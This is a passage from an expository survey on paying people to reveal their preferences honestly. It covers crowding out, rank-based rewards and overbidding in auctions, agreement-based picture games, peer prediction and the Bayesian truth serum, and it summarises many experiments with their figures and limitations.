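The Bold Advisor is better when m is above €50. At €20 he costs her €10 on average while the Cautious Advisor earns her €5, and at €80 the figures are gains of €35 and €20. Someone who cares only about the average should therefore switch advisors as the payment rises, with no bias at all. The 58 participants moved in that direction, choosing the Bold Advisor 29.7% of the time at €30 or less and 47.4% at €70 or more. (These figures include rounds in which a loss also wiped out the payment, where the Cautious Advisor is better at every amount on offer.)

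People used the advice less sensibly. Advice can't change the odds, so whichever advisor people choose, their average confidence in escaping the loss should stay at 50%. It was 48.9% with low payments but 56.6% with high ones. Some presumably forgot that the Bold Advisor also recommends half of the bad gambles. Higher payments therefore distorted beliefs somewhat, but the share of mistaken decisions rose only slightly, from just under 20% at low payments.

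Students who expect $30 watch different videos from students who expect $3, so the two groups know different things about insects when they decide. Even if their choice of videos is sensible, it complicates measuring their preferences. A researcher who wants to compare their answers would have to give everyone the same information.

### Does the damage last?

Crowding out would be a bigger problem if it continued after the payment stopped. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own diet to explain the difference between a temporary effect and a lasting one. They ate more pasta after moving to Italy, either because pasta suited the surroundings or because they had acquired a taste for it. If they had acquired a taste for it, they would still eat more pasta after returning home.

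Researchers have run this test on payments for protecting forests, water and other natural resources. In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 people who use such resources in real life made 44,540 decisions. On average, people conserved more when they were paid, and after the payments stopped they did not conserve less than they had before the payments began. Monash University's *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?* puts the number of experiments at 16 and reports that payments had the most effect on people who had conserved little at first. That fits the idea that payments crowd out less motivation in people who had little to begin with, though these people also had the most room to improve.

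Many of these experiments were short, and Vorlaufer and colleagues doubt how far the results apply elsewhere. But *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, by Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues, reports longer-term evidence from Uganda that supports the same conclusion. In an experiment with Colombian farmers, Moros, Vélez and colleagues found that, after a temporary payment ended, contributions at worst returned to their earlier level.

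These results suggest that payments are unlikely to do lasting damage to people's motives, at least in conservation. They are weaker evidence about what happens while the money is on offer, which was the subject of the Swiss surveys. A payment can weaken a motive while more than making up for the loss, and the motive can recover once the payment ends. An average near zero could also result from some people's motives weakening while others' grew stronger.

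Studies of work show that finding crowding out can depend on which workers are compared. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (2026), a meta-analysis of why people write free software, found no sign of crowding out, but its evidence is correlational, and firms may hire the volunteers who already enjoy the work. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives* compared the same paid workers under different conditions and found crowding out even with strong incentives, although a minority reported that their motivation grew. Both papers study effort, so they provide only indirect evidence about what people prefer.

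Very small payments don't always backfire. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) describes offering people 5, 20 or 50 cents for their purchase histories, and the share who agreed rose with the amount. The researchers warn against treating these sums as the price people put on their privacy. A well-known university made the request, and people who trusted it may have accepted less than they would have wanted from someone else.

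## Competition and rewards for rank

Researchers sometimes pay participants according to how they rank against each other, for example with a gift card for the top scorer. A rank-based reward changes which answer pays best, even for people who care only about the money. Some people also enjoy winning or dislike contests, and their answers may change for that reason. Either effect can make a cautious person gamble, so researchers need an experiment designed to tell the two effects apart.

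### One prize for five players

Suppose five people each choose between a safe option that scores 5 points and a risky one that scores 10 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky option averages 4 points, so if the researcher pays $1 per point, anyone who dislikes risk or is neutral toward it takes the safe option.

Now suppose the researcher gives one prize to the top scorer and breaks ties at random. If four players choose the safe option and the fifth does too, all five tie and she wins with probability 0.2. If she chooses the risky option instead, she wins whenever she scores 10, which happens with probability 0.4. The risky option doubles her chance of the prize even though its average score is lower.

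A participant's attitude to risk makes no difference here, as with the binarized scoring rule, because only her chance of winning the prize matters. Even a very cautious participant should gamble, so a researcher who treated her points as money would wrongly conclude that she loves risk.

Gambling is also the better choice if some of the others gamble. If one other player gambles, for example, a safe player can win only if that gamble fails. She then ties with three others, so her chance of winning is 0.6 × 1/4, or 15%.

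| Other players who gamble | Chance of winning with the safe option | Chance of winning with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 15% | 32% |
| 2 | 12% | 26% |
| 3 | 11% | 22% |
| 4 | 13% | 20% |

If all five work this out, they all gamble. Each then has a 20% chance of winning, the same as if everyone had played safe, and the average score falls from 5 to 4.

The result depends on the number of players and prizes. With two players, a player whose rival plays safe wins half the time by playing safe and 40% of the time by gambling, so she should play safe. With five players and four prizes, only the lowest scorer gets no prize. A player facing four safe rivals then wins a prize 80% of the time by playing safe and 40% of the time by gambling, so even someone who likes risk should choose the safe option and look cautious.

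A player can have reason to gamble here even if she doesn't enjoy winning. If the prize is worth M dollars to her and the pleasure of winning is worth another w, she compares 0.4(M + w) from gambling with 0.2(M + w) from not gambling, so she gambles whatever w is. To measure w, a researcher needs either a task in which winning can cost money or two tasks with the same payments and chances, only one of which involves a rival.

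### Bids above a known value

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding above the item's value to the bidder can only add wins that lose money. When experimenters set that value for each bidder (induced values), they can measure each overbid exactly.

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, found that prices in second-price auctions persistently exceeded the theoretical prediction, although every bidder knew what the item was worth to her. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, compared each bid with the bidder's value. They drew each student's value at random between $0 and $28.30, and counted a bid as equal to the value if it was within 5 cents of it.

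| Bidders in the auction | Bids below value | Bids equal to value | Bids above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |

Students bid about a dollar more than their values on average, whether the value was high or low. Against four rivals who bid exactly their values, someone with a value of $20 who bids $21.08 loses only about 3 cents on average. In the auctions with five bidders, winners lost money about a quarter of the time. But each student won only about one auction in five, and so had few chances to learn from a loss. Only 2 of 21 students had settled on bidding exactly their value by the end.

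Other groups of bidders make different mistakes. *Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 2008), a survey of later experiments, describes a study by Garratt, Walker and Wooders of people who regularly bid for silver dollars on eBay. These bidders bid too little 41% of the time and too much 38%. Those who also sold on eBay were especially likely to bid too little, perhaps because a dealer makes money only by buying below value.

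### Misreading, spite and the joy of winning

Kagel and Levin (1993) attribute overbidding to misunderstanding. Bidders see that a higher bid wins more often and that they usually pay less than they bid, so bidding high seems harmless, and they don't consider what they gain from the extra wins.

Joy of winning would also explain the students' bids. If winning is worth an extra dollar to someone with value v, she gains from winning at any price below v + 1, so she should bid v + 1. This predicts the same markup at every value, which is roughly what the students added. She should also stay in a rising-price auction until the price reaches v + 1, but bidders in those auctions soon learn to stop at their values. Kagel and Levin conclude that joy of winning can't explain the bids unless people enjoy winning more with sealed bids. Their argument is strong but not conclusive, because a bidder in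 a rising-price auction can see that the price has passed her value, and knowing that she would lose money by winning may spoil the pleasure.

A spiteful bidder wants to reduce the winner's profit. If she expects to lose, she can do this by bidding high, since her losing bid may set the price. She is least likely to win by accident when her rival's value is far above her own. Cooper and Fang (2008), in *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, tested this in two-person auctions by giving some bidders rough information about their rival's value. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was similar to their own, which Cooper and Fang take as support for a modified version of the joy-of-winning hypothesis. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was much higher, as expected if bidders are spiteful.

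Cooper and Fang's experiment also shows signs that bidders misunderstood the rule. Some bidders could buy information about their rival, which is useless to anyone who understands the rule and wants only money. The people who overbid most bought it more often, though a spiteful bidder would also have a use for it. Bidders also became less likely to overbid after a mistake that cost them money.

Misunderstanding probably explains most ordinary overbidding, because the overbids largely disappear when a rising price makes the mistake obvious. Spite seems to matter mainly when people know something about their rivals. In an experiment by Andreoni, Che and Kim, 77% of bids equaled the bidder's value when rivals' values were secret, but far fewer did when bidders knew their rivals' values. None of these studies measures how much of the average overbid comes from each cause. In *Optimistic Irrationality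 and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, Georganas, Levin and McGee (2016) model bidders as irrationally optimistic, which is closer to misunderstanding than to a taste for winning.

If people enjoy beating others, they should bid less against a computer than against a person. The evidence conflicts. *Going, going, gone* (Bennett, Mullard and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Teubner and colleagues in which people bid less and were less emotionally aroused when facing computerized rivals. The 2008 survey cites two other experiments that found no difference in bids.

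One might expect paying bidders by rank to increase overbidding. Suppose two bidders have one auction left, with values between 0 and 10, and the leader is four points ahead with a value of 5. If she bids 5, her rival could win at that price, gain up to 5 points and overtake her. Bidding 8, which is above her value, guarantees that she finishes first, because he can gain at most 2 points if he wins the auction and she can lose at most 3 if she wins it.

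Yet Shogren, Parkhurst and McIntosh (2006), in *Second-price auction tournament*, found that people bid more honestly when rank determined their pay. Ten bidders competed for points over 20 auctions. The top scorer earned $120, the second $80 and the bottom three $5 each. Values ranged from 0 to 20, and bidders overbid by an average of 0.96 in the tournament, compared with 6.28 in ordinary auctions. A few extremely high bids must have inflated the second figure, since its standard deviation was 63.51. The person with the highest value won 55% of the tournament auctions and 42.5% of the ordinary ones, a more modest improvement.

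Shogren and colleagues suspect the tournament made people more careful because a mistake could cost them a large prize. Bidders also didn't know their rank, so they couldn't tell when an overbid would protect a lead. The result might have been different with a public leaderboard.

### Measuring a taste for competition

In the standard test of competitiveness, which Niederle and Vesterlund published in 2007, people add up numbers and choose between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a tournament that pays only the winner. Men choose the tournament about twice as often as women. But a tournament is also a gamble, and it attracts people who overrate their ability. Researchers usually correct for measured risk attitudes and confidence and call whatever remains a taste for competition, so errors in those measurements are counted as part of the taste. When Gillen and colleagues corrected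 for such errors, a taste for competition no longer helped explain the gap between men and women.

Lozano and Reuben (2022), in *Measuring Preferences for Competition*, removed the difference in risk between competitive and individual pay instead of trying to correct for it. They asked 224 people in Maastricht how likely they were to solve the most sums in their group. Each person then filled in price lists that offered a choice between the two kinds of pay. In one list, competitive pay was €4 per correct sum for the group's winner and €1 for everyone else. Individual pay was also €4 or €1 per correct sum, but a random draw decided which, and the chance of €4 rose from row to row.

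Suppose a woman thinks she has a 35% chance of winning. If she cares only about money, she should compete while the random draw offers less than a 35% chance of €4, and then switch. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because both sides offer the same two amounts and she just needs the better chance of the larger one. If she keeps competing until the draw offers about 42.5%, she is giving up 7.5 percentage points to compete. With 10 correct sums, the two possible payments are €40 and €10, so competing is worth about 0.075 × €30, or €2.25, to her. In general,

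value of competing = (chance at which she switches − her believed chance of winning) × (high payment − low payment)

A negative value means the participant would pay to avoid competing. About three-quarters of the participants switched sensibly in at least three of the five lists, and Lozano and Reuben classified them as follows.

| Group size | Seek competition | Avoid competition | No consistent preference |
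|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.5% | 34.6% | 28.8% |
| 6 | 51.2% | 23.2% | 25.6% |

The median value of competing was about zero in groups of three and €2.27 in groups of six. Men and women did not differ significantly.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain these results. People's stated chance of winning always appeared near the middle of the list, so people who answered at random would look roughly neutral about competition. The stated chances are a bigger worry, because Lozano and Reuben paid for them with the binarized scoring rule, which can pull reports toward 50%. Someone who thinks her chance is 20% but reports 35% will switch early and seem to dislike competition.

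Part of the effect of group size may also come from how the screen converted between rank and chance of winning. Participants could state either their chance of winning or their rank among all participants, and the screen calculated the other. Someone who is better than 80% of people beats two random rivals 64% of the time but five only 33% of the time. If her confidence falls less steeply than the calculated chance as the group grows, she will seem to enjoy large contests.

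Competitive pay also depends on skill and has unknown odds, while individual pay depends on a draw with known odds. People who like to bet on their own ability would therefore appear to seek competition, and people who dislike unknown odds would appear to avoid it.

### What first place is worth

Shechter and Hardisty (2020), in *Preferences for rank in competition*, measured how much people care about each rank when there is no prize. More than 3,000 people imagined an anonymous contest to take the most steps in a month or solve the most puzzles in ten minutes. They chose between a guaranteed rank, such as third out of six, and a gamble between first and last place. The researchers varied the odds until each person found the two options about equally good. If that happened at a 40% chance of first place, third place had a utility of 0.4 for that person, on a scale from 0 for last place to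 1 for first.

On a scale from 0 for last place to 1 for first, the average results of the largest study imply a utility of about 0.57 for second place and 0.22 for fifth. Falling from first to second lowers utility by 0.43, about twice as much as falling from fifth to last. In the two studies of six-person contests, about 80% of people valued the step from second to first more than the step from third to second, and about 70% valued the step from last to fifth more than the step from fifth to fourth. Shechter and Hardisty conclude that people take risks to reach first place and avoid risks that could land them in last.

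Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who answered every question at random would show each pattern 75% of the time. This happens because the scale fixes first place at 1 and last place at 0, while random answers for the other ranks average 0.5. Most participants were clearly not answering at random, since 72% in one study and 86% in the other gave utilities that never fell as the rank improved, and random answers would do that only about 5% of the time. The finding that first place matters more than avoiding last is more convincing, because random answers would make the two equally important on average. But the contests were imaginary, and people may care less about rank when they have to walk for a month in a real contest.

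### Competing for a quiz prize

In *Competing for Its Own Sake*, Wang studied whether people enjoy competing when it doesn't change their expected earnings. In June 2025, 787 Americans on the online platform Prolific took a four-minute puzzle quiz. Some competed against another participant and could see that person's correct answers add up on screen. Others worked alone and had to reach a score of 6, roughly the median. Success was worth $4 to everyone. In the gain version, people started with $2 and could earn $4 more, while in the loss version they started with $6 and could lose $4.

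| | Gain, alone | Gain, competing | Loss, alone | Loss, competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 5.29 | 4.73 | 4.99 |
| Lowest payment to take a similar quiz alone | $1.23 | $1.09 | $1.55 | $1.34 |

Wang expected competition to be pleasant when people could gain money and unpleasant when they could lose it, but it raised enjoyment by about a quarter of a point in both versions. The increase was significant only when the two versions were combined (p = 0.044). The threat of loss may have been weak because Prolific doesn't let researchers cut advertised pay, and some participants may have known this. Everyone in the loss version received the full $6.

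People enjoyed competing even though it made them less confident. Of the competitors, 63% thought they had won, while 78% of those working alone thought they had reached the target. Among people with the same belief about their success, competitors rated their enjoyment 0.45 points higher. Wang attributes this difference to the pleasure of competing itself. However, participants stated these beliefs after the quiz, and those who had enjoyed it may have been more inclined to think they had done well.

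The comparison has other weaknesses. Wang ran the four groups one after another on the same day, so they may have attracted different people. Competitors also had a moving score to watch, which might make a quiz more fun even without rivalry. Wang notes that competition for larger stakes could be stressful rather than enjoyable.

The payments in the table's second row are the most relevant to preference experiments. Competitors said they would take another quiz without an opponent for $1.22 on average, compared with $1.39 for people who had worked alone the first time. Wang suggests that the competitors mistook their enjoyment of the contest for enjoyment of the puzzles. If so, competition can change what people say they want even after it ends. The payments were hypothetical, though, and the difference was only 17 cents (p = 0.033).

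### Does competition change the value of a mug?

Most of this research measures how people feel about competing itself: what they would give up to enter a contest, how much they care about their rank or how much they enjoy the experience. It doesn't show whether competing changes how much they value other things. Someone can love contests and still value a mug at $7.50 whether or not she is in one. The auctions with assigned values can't show this either, because the experimenter decides what the item is worth.

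Evidence about gambles is limited. Kuziemko and colleagues gave six people different amounts of money, showed everyone the ranking, and offered each a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with the same average. Winning the gamble could raise a person's rank, and losing could lower it. People in last place gambled significantly more often than the others, but there was no such increase among those near the top. Rank seems to have changed the choices of people in last place even though it carried no prize.

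Isaac and James estimated the same people's attitudes to risk using both the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule and auctions in which the winner pays her own bid. People who looked more cautious than others in the auctions tended to look less cautious under the rule. They bid against computers in the auctions, so a wish to beat other people is unlikely to explain the difference. Still, a researcher who used bids from a contest to predict choices outside one could go badly wrong.

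*Vickrey Auction vs BDM* (Flynn, Kah and Kerschbamer, 2015) came closest to a direct test of the effect of competition. People bid for a lottery either in a second-price auction or under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rule, which sets the price at random. The choice of method should make no difference to a selfish person who understands both. People bid less against a rival than against a random price, although joy of winning should have made them bid more. Kindness toward the rival didn't explain the difference, because altruistic participants weren't responsible for it. Uncertainty about the price may have played a part, since bidders under the random-price rule usually know how likely each price is, while bidders in an auction have to guess what others will do.

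There seem to be no direct tests with ordinary goods. A good test would have people choose among the same mugs under one of three rewards: a flat fee, a prize given at random to one person in five, or a prize for the top scorer of five. Comparing the two prizes would separate the effect of competing from the effect of having a chance to win something. But a mug has no correct price, so the researcher would first have to decide what earns points, and participants would have a reason to give whatever answer scores best. Another useful test would check whether people paid by rank gamble as they should according to the five-player example.

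## Rewards for matching or predicting other people's answers

Researchers can't mark a statement of taste right or wrong, because only the participant knows which mug she likes best, but they can compare her answer with other people's. The simplest reward based on this comparison is an agreement reward, which gives a participant money or points for choosing the same answer as someone else. Under this rule, people with unusual tastes earn more by hiding them. More complicated rules are meant to remove that incentive, but tests of them have had mixed results.

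### Two picture games

In 2009 the computer scientists Severin Hacker and Luis von Ahn published a study of Matchin, an online game for two players. Both players see the same pair of images, and each clicks the one they think the other prefers. They score if they click the same image. Tens of thousands of people played and made millions of judgments. Hacker and von Ahn compared several ways of combining these judgments into a single ranking.

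*Learning Consensus Opinion* (Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin, 2009) describes a similar game, Picture This, which Microsoft ran to improve its image search. Two players saw a search term, such as "microphone", and the same set of images. Each picked the image that best matched the term in their own opinion. The first round had three images. If the players agreed, both earned one point for each image on the screen, and the next round had one more image, up to nine. If they disagreed, they earned nothing and the next round had one fewer, down to two. A game ended after two minutes or 100 points, and players could exchange points for T-shirts, music, software or computer hardware.

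Rewarding players for matching answers can encourage cheating. The game showed each player the images in a different order, because two partners who always clicked the first image would otherwise agree every time. It also gave no points for agreeing that none of the images was good, since players could have given that answer in every round.

Over 34 days, players made about 5.2 million choices among search results for 427 terms. The paper counts these as 18 million preferences because someone who picks one image out of several prefers it to each of the others.

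Bennett and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the images. The simplest gave each image the score

(times chosen + 1) / (times shown + 2)

This underrates a good image that happened to appear beside better ones. The second method accounts for the other images shown by fitting the logit formula, with the images' scores in place of utilities and choice precision fixed at 1. This means finding the scores that make the players' choices most likely. The third method, borrowed from a program that predicts moves in the board game Go, keeps a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for each image's score and updates both after every choice.

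The researchers tested the rankings by using one group of players to predict another group's choices. The second and third methods made about a third as many errors as the search engine's ranking, and the simplest method did almost as well.

### How a minority taste disappears

Suppose 70% of players prefer image A, 30% prefer image B, and each player earns 10 cents for giving the same answer as a random partner. If the partner answers truthfully, a player who prefers B has a 30% chance of matching by saying B and a 70% chance by saying A, so lying raises the player's expected pay from 3 cents to 7. If everyone who prefers B lies, every answer in the data is A, and the researcher can't tell these players from a group in which nobody prefers B. A player who then went back to saying B would earn nothing, because no partner would give the same answer.

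If a share p of people prefer the more popular option and a match is worth r, someone in the minority gains

r × (2p − 1)

by lying. In the example that is 4 cents. If telling the truth is worth 2 cents to her, she lies when the split is 70–30 but not when it is 55–45, where lying would gain her only 1 cent. Rare tastes are therefore the first to vanish from the data.

She also has to know that she is in the minority. People tend to think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves. If she believes that 60% of players share her taste for B, she will say B and expect to be paid for it. Because of this mistake, some players still report their minority tastes truthfully, but the researcher can't tell which tastes these are.

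Filtering the answers can do similar damage even when everyone is honest. If 70% of players choose A and 30% choose B, two random players both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time. Keeping only the rounds in which they agree raises A's share from 70% to 84%. Bennett and colleagues filtered their test data this way because they took agreement as a sign that a choice was trustworthy. But they also built the rankings with and without the filter, and all three methods did slightly better with the disagreements left in, even at predicting choices on which players agreed.

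### What agreement data measure

Bennett and colleagues argue that the reward encourages players to give their actual opinion, because this is a good way to reach agreement. That is true for players with common tastes. Their test can't show whether it is true for players with unusual tastes, because the players who supplied the predictions and the players whose choices they predicted were all paid for agreeing. If people with unusual tastes had hidden them in both groups, the predictions would have looked even more accurate. Human partners agreed about 49% of the time, compared with 28% for random clicking, but this shows only that they were paying attention. A comparison group with flat pay would have been a better check.

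Such data measure what people believe about common taste. That is the stated task in Matchin, but players score by guessing their partner's click, which is also a guess. If both players privately prefer B but think that most people like A, they both click A and score. A ranking built from such rounds would put A first even if most people preferred B.

People's beliefs about what others like contain some information about the people who hold them. Hacker and von Ahn found that choices on a specially selected set of images helped predict a player's gender. Men and women were guessing the tastes of the same pool of strangers, so their own tastes, or at least their experience of what the people around them like, must have influenced their guesses.

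For an image search engine, common taste is probably the right thing to measure, since one list of results has to serve everyone. Agreement rewards are less suitable when a researcher wants detail. In the ESP Game, another of von Ahn's inventions, two players type words to describe an image and score when they type the same one. Bennett and colleagues point out that quick matches earn more, so players have reason to type short, obvious words such as the main color. (Whether players enjoy these games enough to give better answers is a separate question.)

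Researchers can also reward people for predicting a known fact instead of another player's guess. *A Game-with-a-Purpose for Recommender Systems* (Smyth, Rafter and Banks, 2015) describes a Facebook game in which 27 students matched films to their friends. Players scored points for picking a film the friend was already known to like, and earned extra for matches that few others had made, the opposite of an agreement reward. Among groups of friends, over 90% of the recommendations based on these guesses were satisfactory, compared with 70% to 80% in a group who didn't know each other's tastes well. With so few players, the result shows little more than that the idea can work.

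### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Suppose people who prefer B think 40% of others do too, while people who prefer A think only 20% of others prefer B. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses this difference to reward honesty. The researcher treats each participant's answer as a forecast of whether a randomly chosen partner will answer B. Answering B counts as a forecast of 40%, and answering A counts as a forecast of 20%. The researcher then pays the participant $1 minus the square of the forecast's error, counting the partner's answer as 1 for B and 0 for A.

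If she prefers B and her partner is honest, she expects 76 cents from answering B and 72 cents from answering A. Someone who prefers A expects 84 cents from answering A and 80 cents from answering B. Under a reward for agreement, the woman who prefers B would have lied and answered A, since she thinks that answer is more common. But the researcher needs to know the 40% and 20% figures in advance, and usually doesn't.

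The psychologist Drazen Prelec published a way around this problem in 2004. His Bayesian truth serum asks each respondent for her own answer and for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. Her own answer, k, earns the information score

log(share of people who chose k / average predicted share for k)

An answer scores well if it is surprisingly common, meaning more common than people predicted. Its score is the natural logarithm of the share of people who chose it divided by the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Suppose 30% choose B when the average prediction was 25%, and 70% choose A when the average prediction was 75%. B then scores log(0.30/0.25), about 0.18, and A scores log(0.70/0.75), about −0.07. The minority answer earns more, although under a reward for agreement it would have earned less than half as much as A.

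Respondents also earn a score for their predictions:

α × the sum over all answers k of [actual share of k × log(her predicted share of k / actual share of k)]

The researcher chooses α, which sets how much predictions count. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. With α at 1, predicting 80% for A and 20% for B in the example would score about −0.03.

People can expect their own honest answer to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average prediction. In the example with beliefs of 40% and 20%, a woman who prefers B expects 40% of people to answer B. She also knows that people who prefer A will predict a lower share, so she expects the average prediction to be about 28%, which would make B surprisingly common. A man who prefers A expects 80% of people to choose it and the average prediction to be about 76%, so he expects A to be surprisingly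 common. Each does best by telling the truth, but they can't both be right, so a low score doesn't prove that someone lied. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, compare such people with two students who give different answers in an exam, each believing their own to be correct.

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. He assumed that people start with the same beliefs about the population and treat their own opinion as evidence about it, following the rules of probability. He also assumed a sample so large that no single answer affects the share of people giving each answer. There is good evidence that people treat their own opinion as a clue to others'. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent"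 thought more of their fellow students would be willing than those who refused did. It is doubtful that people start with the same beliefs, and Weaver and Prelec concede that people with the same opinion make quite different predictions.

The proof also assumes that people want the highest average score, but many experiments pay a bonus to the top third or top half of scorers. As with other rank-based rewards, taking risks can then improve a person's chance of winning. If people predict that 25% will choose B and only 20% do, B scores −0.22 and A scores 0.06. If 30% do, B scores 0.18 and A scores −0.07. Someone who needs a high score to win the bonus may therefore choose B regardless of her actual opinion. This should matter less in a long survey, where good and bad luck tend to cancel out across questions.

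### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec tested whether the truth serum makes people honest by asking them which names and terms they recognized from a list in which a third of the items were invented. In the first experiment, 133 people could win a $25 prize, which went either to the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores or to a random third. In the second, 117 students earned either a payment based on their score for each item or a flat 25 cents. In both experiments, some participants also received a bonus of 10 or 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie. The table shows the share of items people said they recognized.

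| Payment | First experiment, real items | First experiment, invented items | Second experiment, real items | Second experiment, invented items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Ordinary pay and bonus | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the bonus. It also reduced false claims when there was no bonus, perhaps because people took more care. In the first experiment they spent about a minute longer on the questions.

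Participants can't have worked out for themselves that honesty paid, because nobody showed them the formula. Weaver and Prelec told them only that an MIT professor had invented the scoring method, that the journal *Science* had published it, and that people who tell the truth score higher overall. They warn that a fuller explanation might confuse people or encourage them to game the system. Withholding it may be sensible, given that students who saw the details of the binarized scoring rule lied more often. But the announcement alone, without the payments, could have produced the improvement.

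Weaver and Prelec tried to rule this out with a third experiment, in which 27 people were paid for each item without any explanation or request to be honest. They claimed to recognize fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they were significantly more honest than people who received flat pay. So people can learn from the payments alone, although the sample was tiny, the learning took dozens of items, and few surveys show respondents what they have earned after every question.

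In a fourth experiment, everyone earned a bonus for claiming to recognize items. People who had signed an oath to be honest claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for people who were also paid using the truth serum.

The fifth experiment is closest to an ordinary study of preferences. People voted on whether each participant should donate $4 to the US National Endowment for the Arts. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favor. When it was imaginary, 76% were in favor without truth-serum pay and 47% with it. Weaver and Prelec say the pay eliminated hypothetical bias. But the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the true rates for the binding vote and the paid imaginary vote could easily differ by 20 percentage points. An earlier experiment by Barrage and Lee found that the truth serum reduced the bias but did not remove it.

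### Happiness, health and unpopular opinions

The truth serum seems to have much less effect when respondents have no bonus tempting them to lie, as is the case for most survey respondents. In *Incentives in surveys*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) tested it on questions about happiness and health with 864 American participants. Some participants received a flat $2.58. The others received between $1.29 and $3.87 depending on their truth-serum score, according to a working-paper version of the study (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2019). Participants said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, anger and stress the day before. They also made imaginary medical choices, for example between ten years in poor health and a shorter life in full health.

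The truth serum didn't change these answers or reduce false claims to recognize invented language terms. Baillon and colleagues call this consistent with Weaver and Prelec, who they say found an effect only when people earned a bonus for each item. But in Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, false claims fell from 24% to 13% without any bonus. The results may differ because Baillon and colleagues told participants that some terms were invented, while Weaver and Prelec did not.

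Other participants found an answer already filled in and had to drag it out of a box to change it. Baillon and colleagues chose defaults that contradicted what most people would say, such as "no" for enjoyment, and people gave these answers more often than they would have without the default. Truth-serum pay reduced this bias in the questions about emotions, apparently by getting people to make more effort, but not in the health questions. Such pay may therefore help when people are careless, though researchers could also avoid the bias by leaving out the default.

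Two recent tests used opinions. Both were registered reports, meaning the researchers fixed their plans before collecting data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat an earlier study in which truth-serum pay had changed people's answers to philosophical questions, such as whether torture is ever permissible. They found no significant difference between truth-serum pay and ordinary pay. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes one's own, even without a bonus. If it does, comparing the truth serum with an ordinary survey mixes the effect of the payment with the effect of the extra question.

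Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, gave 877 people ten statements that many would be embarrassed to agree with, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. People with truth-serum pay agreed less, averaging about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25 for those with ordinary pay. Neville and Williams had expected truth-serum pay to make people admit to more agreement. Paying some people half of their bonus midway, to show that the offer was genuine, made no difference.

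Neville and Williams suggest that people who knew researchers would score their answers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also admit that they may have misjudged which answers were honest. Someone who thinks harder about whether young people are more productive at work may sincerely decide that they aren't. Without something like the invented items, we can't tell which group was more truthful. Most participants, 96% in one group and 76% in the other, knew the bonus went to the top half of scorers, but this doesn't show that they understood how to get a high score.

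### When everyone else is guessing

Honesty is one equilibrium under the truth serum, but another is for everyone to answer at random, which tells the researcher nothing. Suppose everyone flips a coin to choose between A and B and predicts a 50–50 split. Each answer then scores log(0.50/0.50), which is zero, and nobody gains by switching to the truth.

A more realistic danger is that everyone with an embarrassing opinion hides it. If 2% of people admit to the opinion and everyone predicted 2%, admitting it also scores zero, the same as denying it. Honest answers can even earn less than lies if enough people lie. Weaver and Prelec calculated truth serum scores for participants in their first experiment who had earned a bonus for each item they claimed to know and had not been told about the truth serum. In that group, claiming to know an invented item scored higher than denying it.

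One reply is that respondents earn more when everyone is honest. Prelec showed that no equilibrium gives higher information scores than honesty. But if α is 1, everyone's information and prediction scores add up to zero, so the group earns no more from honesty than from answering by coin flip. Honest respondents gain from surprisingly common answers but lose as much from imperfect predictions, whereas coin flippers predict perfectly and lose nothing. The group also gains nothing from honesty if the researcher has fixed total pay, as when a set number of people receive a bonus.

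A better reply is that strangers answering a survey alone can't agree on a scheme for flipping coins, especially if they don't know the formula. If they believe they will be rewarded for honesty, telling the truth is the obvious choice. This argument is weaker for embarrassing opinions, because people can all hide those without coordinating.

Researchers can also take the scores from an earlier sample, as Weaver and Prelec did in their third experiment. The score for each answer is then fixed before a respondent starts, so she has no reason to worry about whether others in her survey are lying. People in the earlier sample still have to be reasonably honest, or the fixed scores will reward respondents for telling the same lies.

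## Preference questions presented as games

Researchers can turn a preference question into a game by scoring players on whether they match each other, by adding points, levels, opponents or a story, or simply by calling the task a game. Games reach people who would never fill in a survey, and people enjoy them more. But a player who wants to win has a reason to answer falsely whenever a false answer helps. In the most careful test so far, players also answered less accurately than people doing a plain task, even though inaccurate answers gained them nothing.

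### How a game rewards a false answer

In *Intrinsic Elicitation*, Gundry and Deterding (2018) argue that wanting to win gives people a reason to answer but can also give them a reason to lie. Lying about one's favorite ice cream would be odd in a survey but may be good play in a game, where other players may resent someone who doesn't try to win.

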